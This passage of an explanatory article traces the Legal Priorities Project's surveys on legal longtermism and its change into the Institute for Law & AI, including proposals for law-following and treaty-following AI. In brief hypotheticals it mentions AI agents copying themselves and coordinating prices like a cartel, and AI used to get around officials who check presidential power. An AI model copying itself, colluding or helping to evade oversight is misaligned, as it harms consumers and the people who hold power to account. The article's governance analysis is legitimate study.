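They were also optimistic about what law can do. Martínez and Winter report in a Verfassungsblog post that 74.5 per cent agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now. For 1,000 years, 40.9 per cent agreed, and they still outnumbered those who disagreed.

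There is some reason to doubt these numbers. A blog post on the Environmental Law Institute's website gives the results by area of law. For the 100-year question, 86 per cent agreed that environmental law has such mechanisms, compared with 82 per cent for constitutional law, 78 per cent for property law and 77 per cent for international law. All four figures are higher than the one for law as a whole, which is inconsistent, because any mechanism in environmental law is also a mechanism in law. Winter called this one of the funniest results and suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than a general one that it implies. Harris suggests instead that the academics underrated law when the question was abstract. Either way, the answers depended a good deal on how the question was worded. The academics also rated constitutions among the best tools, though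 constitutions last only about 17 years on average.

Artificial intelligence came last of the seven issues in the survey. Only 56 per cent of the academics thought that the law could feasibly and predictably influence the long-term future with regard to AI, compared with 84 per cent for climate change and 65 per cent for synthetic biology. Winter argued that this was because people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to solve the alignment problem.

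The agenda called for surveys of legal researchers who work on AI, but these respondents were legal academics in general. The 44 per cent who did not agree could include people who think AI is harmless, think it is beyond anyone's control, or had never considered it. LPP could learn from the result that it had more persuading to do about AI than about the climate, but not which argument to use.

The academics judged whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving each group standing to sue. Seventy-four per cent thought it did for the environment, 68 per cent for people living in the next 100 years, 59 per cent for animals, 51 per cent for people living later, and just over a third for sentient AI. Almost the same share of lay Americans thought sentient AI should be able to sue. According to the Environmental Law Institute's post, the Supreme Courts of the Philippines and Pakistan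 have granted future generations standing, and some lawyers read cases in Chile and the Netherlands the same way. Harris's claim that future generations have never been allowed to sue is therefore too strong.

Both of these surveys covered only part of the world. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), which LPP had listed in 2022 as a paper by Martínez and Winter, surveyed 2,938 lay people in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. Respondents widely supported increasing legal protection for future people and granting at least some of them personhood and standing. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive now. This is better evidence of agreement across cultures than LPP had before, but none of the ten countries is among the world's poorest,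 where competing present needs are most urgent.

Another paper by the pair, "The ordinary meaning of existential risk", was under review at the end of 2022. According to the Legal Priorities Project's annual report, the paper was about how people ordinarily understand the term and how that might help lawmakers to regulate. Courts often give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning, so a law against "existential risks" might cover much more or much less than its drafters intended.

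### From opinion to law

On Verfassungsblog, Martínez and Winter argued from these surveys that legal longtermism, the view that law ought to protect the far future, is common sense and even "a democratic mandate". They concluded that its supporters should spend less effort defending the principle and more turning it into policy. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), they again argued that experts and lay people widely endorse the principle, whatever their gender, culture or politics.

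Syropoulos (2025) provides some independent support for this in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, which found that Americans underestimate how many others share their concern for future people. If so, politicians may also underestimate how popular the cause is.

But respondents rating groups from 0 to 100 could raise the protection of every group at once, and the Americans did so for all of them except corporations. People favor future generations less when they have to choose. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in which 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later. The less certain the future benefit, the more people preferred to save the present lives, particularly when the future lives were further away. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a certain rescue is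 better than a doubtful one, but distance in time also mattered. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) also cite research in which many people placed distant generations at the edge of their moral concern or outside it. The lawmaking scenarios in the ten-country study had the opposite result, so people's priorities seem to depend on the choice they face.

People's answers may also depend on small details. In the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), researchers who had studied attitudes to human extinction concluded that lay people's views of how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". Most participants treated the long-term consequences as the main consideration once they were asked to suppose that the future would be extraordinarily long and good. Many people have never thought about such questions before being surveyed.

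The supposed mandate is also less clear than the blog post suggests. In the American survey, only 44 per cent of respondents would let people in the near future sue, and 41 per cent people in the far future. A politician who followed the survey would protect future generations more but deny them the right to sue, one of the main tools that legal longtermists discuss.

Martínez and Winter are more careful in the paper on sentient AI. They say that scholars disagree about how much weight lay judgments should have, and that the answer depends on how democratic or technocratic one thinks law should be. They conclude that if law should follow public opinion, legislators should increase protection for sentient AI well beyond its present level, but by some means other than personhood or standing. That follows from the averages, although the call for more protection rests on the same free ratings.

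According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that law should generally reflect lay views is unpopular among researchers in the field, and many treat ordinary opinion as at most one reason among others. Some defend a limited version of the claim for criminal law because they think people obey rules they find fair. Others have studied a lay concept and then argued that the law should reject it. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde took this view of intent because they thought ordinary judgments of it were biased.

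Martínez and Winter make a similar argument on Verfassungsblog. They warn that people overvalue immediate rewards and respond too little to the size of a problem, and they want laws and institutions that account for these biases. But they need a reason to trust the public when it says the future deserves more protection and to distrust it when it prefers the present. They could say that people's considered principles deserve more weight than their choices under pressure, but a critic could reply that those principles are only what people say when nothing is at stake.

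It is also awkward to make a democratic argument for protecting groups that cannot vote. Reformers need to know what present-day Americans would tolerate, and can learn this from a poll, but the respondents would also bear the burden of any protection they granted.

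## 2023 to 2026: the project becomes the Institute for Law & AI and Martínez moves to Chicago

At the end of 2022, LPP was still a small organisation with wide interests. According to its annual report, it had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers and spent about $1.1 million that year. Some researchers worked on AI and international law, and one was asking biosecurity experts which risks and goals a legal strategy against biological catastrophe should prioritise. Daniel Bertram had written a chapter on extreme climate change for the agenda, filling the gap left in 2021.

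By May 2023, when LPP published that report, it had decided to concentrate on AI. Its staff expected very powerful AI much sooner than they once had. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawmakers take the subject seriously, and AI safety researchers had begun to agree on some useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. LPP also found that lawmakers and legal scholars had become warier of longtermism since Bankman-Fried's fall. It planned to focus on American law, because if powerful AI came soon, an American company would probably build it.

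The change affected Martínez more than most. LPP said it would do less research aimed mainly at winning over academics, and its first example was surveys of law professors. On a generous reading of the surveys, LPP also thought it had already made the case that protecting future generations is common sense, so more work on that would bring diminishing returns.

One of his projects did fit the new plans. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski wanted to give real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but different laws to apply, and see which laws led to decisions that reduced the risk. LPP would have learned more about the effects of laws from this experiment than from any opinion survey. LawAI doesn't seem to have published the results.

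LPP was also trying out a new way of evaluating laws, the "Most Important Case Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, most of a law's effect on society may come from a few extremely important cases rather than from how well it works on average. A duty to report AI accidents might produce ten thousand useless forms and one early warning of a disaster, and on this view the warning matters most. Evaluating a law this way requires predicting how it would work in a disaster that has never happened. LPP wanted to experiment with forecasters, and conceded that the hypothesis might fail.

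Money may have played a part in the change of direction. By July 2022, LPP had received nearly $1.2 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry. That is about half the revenue LPP reported for 2020 to 2022 in the tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* page. In 2023 revenue fell by a third, to $963,000, and LPP ended the year with net assets worth about ten weeks of spending. In 2024 it took in $7.85 million, nearly all of it in donations, but it had announced the turn to AI well before the large gifts came.

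The name Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) dates from the winter of 2023 to 2024. On 8 November 2023, Arnold still addressed senators on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Three weeks later, Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow, posted three reports that linked to the project's old website. By April 2024, the slides for Maas's *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) had a LawAI email address. The tax filing for 2024 is still in the name of Legal Priorities Inc, so only the public name seems to have changed.

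### What LawAI does now

LawAI says it works only on AI because its staff became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time" and saw little rigorous legal research on it. LPP was franker about its reasons in 2023, when it admitted that longtermism had become harder to promote. LawAI's mission is now to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law", with no mention of future generations or existential risk.

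According to its *Annual Report 2025*, LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff during the year and spent $5.1 million, more than four times what LPP spent in 2022. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089.

The US team studies regulators' powers, computing power, and liability and insurance. It also drafts model laws and briefs legislative staff. In 2025, Congress considered putting a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. LawAI's lawyers argued that this raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which restricts what the Senate can put in such a bill. Their memos circulated widely in Congress. The moratorium failed in the Senate, but the memos may not have made much difference because the moratorium had many opponents.

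LawAI's influence is easier to see in Europe. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Two former LawAI research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025. LawAI's EU team is also publishing a legal commentary on this part of the Act with the University of Cambridge. The commentary should be well informed, but LawAI's close ties to the regulator may make it less critical of the regulator's work.

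O'Keefe, now LawAI's director of research, writes for the third team, Legal Frontiers, which develops legal ideas for problems that more capable AI is likely to cause.

LawAI's theme for 2026 is "radical optionality". Lawmakers risk stifling useful technology if they act early and losing control of it if they wait, so LawAI wants governments to build up their ability to learn and respond before they settle on detailed rules. A government might, for instance, arrange in advance to borrow technical experts in an emergency. This partly answers the agenda's question of whether lawmakers should wait before regulating, but a legislature with those experts must still decide at some point on incomplete evidence, and until it does, developers carry on under the old rules.

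### What became of the agenda's questions

Many of the questions about AI became part of the work of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In September 2024, it returned to the problem of defining what a safety law covers with a paper on the legal definition of a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time. LawAI also studies thresholds based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. These would exclude robot vacuum cleaners, which Schuett's "ability to iteratively improve" could cover, because they need so little computing power. Computing power is also easy to detect and measure. But it's only a stand-in for danger, and a developer might find ways to stay under the limit, which is one of the problems the US team is working on.

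One question in the agenda was whether existing regulators could oversee AI. LawAI addressed it in a July 2024 policy report on the powers that American agencies already have over frontier models. LawAI has also published differing views on liability. Gabriel Weil calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance, while Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff describe the limits of relying on liability and insurance for safety. The agenda's objection that nobody can collect damages after an extinction still applies.

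The question of whether law could supply an AI's values led to what is now LawAI's best-known idea, law-following AI. Under this proposal, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) would refuse to do anything illegal, even if its owner told it to. This relies less on the law than the agenda's version did, because the agent would have to obey laws but wouldn't have to take its values from them, and some laws are unjust.

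Laws impose duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking an AI cannot break the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two ways to address this. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, or the law could make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights.

O'Keefe prefers to give agents real duties, mainly because AI can do things that no human can. Suppose an agent makes 500 copies of itself, each copy sets prices for a different shop, and all the prices go up together. Five hundred shopkeepers who arranged this would be running a cartel, but one owner of 500 shops may set prices as they like. Asking what a human would have been guilty of doesn't help, because the answer depends on whether the copies count as one human or many. A law written for AI could specify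 how to treat the copies.

In 2025, Winter recommended law-following AI to the European Parliament as democratically legitimate, because voters can change the law and the agents' behaviour would change with it. That would ease the concern in the agenda about AI locking in the values of the past. The approach works less well in a dictatorship, where an agent that obeys every law would refuse to help a banned newspaper. LawAI describes agents as obeying "some set of laws", which allows unjust laws to be excluded but requires someone to decide which laws to include.

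LawAI has also kept up the agenda's interest in treaties. Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed "treaty-following AI" in December 2025. For example, two countries that agreed not to attack each other's satellites would have more reason to trust each other if their military AI agents would refuse orders to break the agreement. Inspection is the hard part, because each country would need to know that the other had not secretly replaced its agents.

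Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, has warned of an American version of the agenda's scenario in which a government uses AI to make its power permanent. He describes a "Unitary Artificial Executive", a president who uses AI to get around the officials who now limit presidential power by refusing, delaying or leaking.

LawAI dropped most of the rest of the agenda. Synthetic biology, space governance and animal law, which Winter and colleagues had all covered, are not among the workstreams on LawAI's *Research* page. Neither is climate change. LawAI now covers biology only as something AI might make more dangerous, as in an October 2026 report on biological risks from general-purpose models. Within AI, suffering risks and the sharing of huge profits have no workstream either. LawAI's recent pieces are often about the news, including rogue OpenAI models, Anthropic's stock market listing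 and its court case against the US government, whereas most of the AI scenarios in the 2021 agenda were hypothetical.

### Artificial minds since the survey

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) seems to have published nothing since 2021 on whether the law should protect artificial minds for their own sake. Its catalogue lists four of about 85 items under "Personhood & Sentience", presumably including Martínez and Winter's survey, which LawAI still hosts. Its later work on the legal status of AI is about control and responsibility. O'Keefe, for example, thinks there may be good reasons to give AI agents some rights, but takes no position on whether the law should do so.

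Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go furthest. They ask how to tell which AI did something when AI agents can copy, split and merge. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Agents would need the company's money to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. The company would then come to behave like a single person whom the threat of damages could deter. The argument does not depend on whether the agents feel anything. An A-corp would have several powers that most Americans in the surveys did not want to give to AI, though calling it a company might make it easier to accept.

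Idaho passed a law denying AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. But according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, such laws don't address whether something that is not a person could run a corporation, so they may still allow an A-corp. The article also mentions welfare laws as one way to recognise AI's moral status, if it turns out to have any. A state could pass such a law without making AI a person.

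The agenda's question about uncertainty is therefore still open. Scholars such as Sebo and Robert Long think that AI might be conscious or become so. Sebo is still a research affiliate of LawAI, so the organisation still has a link to the subject, but it has put its staff and money elsewhere. That may be a sensible division of labour, but LawAI should have to justify it by the agenda's own method, since the authors had ranked astronomical suffering among the worst things that could happen.

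### Who took up the agenda

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, included the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and synthetic biology in a briefing packet for a meeting on AI and biology, along with Schuett's paper on defining AI. So somebody preparing the meeting found the questions useful, though that doesn't mean anyone acted on them. By then LPP was already moving away from biosecurity.

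Arbel, who co-wrote the 2024 agenda on law and AI safety, is now a research affiliate of LawAI. Connections like this are weak evidence that the 2021 text influenced later work, because lawyers who worry about the same technology would probably have found each other anyway.

### Martínez at Chicago

Martínez left his research post at LawAI in 2024 and moved to the University of Chicago Law School, where he is Earl B. Dickerson Fellow and Instructor in Law. In 2025 he taught a seminar there called Law, Mind & Brain. LawAI's latest annual report, from May 2026, still lists him as a board member.

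The tax filings list Martínez as treasurer in every year from 2020 to 2024. He received nothing in 2020 or 2021, $34,533 in 2022, and about $16,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, amounts consistent with part-time work.

In 2022 Martínez shared an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh, then think, for a study of why contracts are so hard to read. He and his co-authors concluded that the difficulty comes more from the writing than from the law. Lawyers often put a long definition between the subject and verb of a sentence, which makes it hard for readers to keep the subject in mind.

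Martínez also disputed a well-known claim by OpenAI, which said when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 that the model had scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), he argued that this ranking relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and only the 15th on the essays. Newer models have made the result outdated, but the mistake is easy to repeat because a percentile depends as much on the other candidates as on the model.

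This work is relevant to LawAI's main idea because an AI agent has to work out what the law means before it can refuse to break it. Martínez is not an author of LawAI's main papers on law-following AI.
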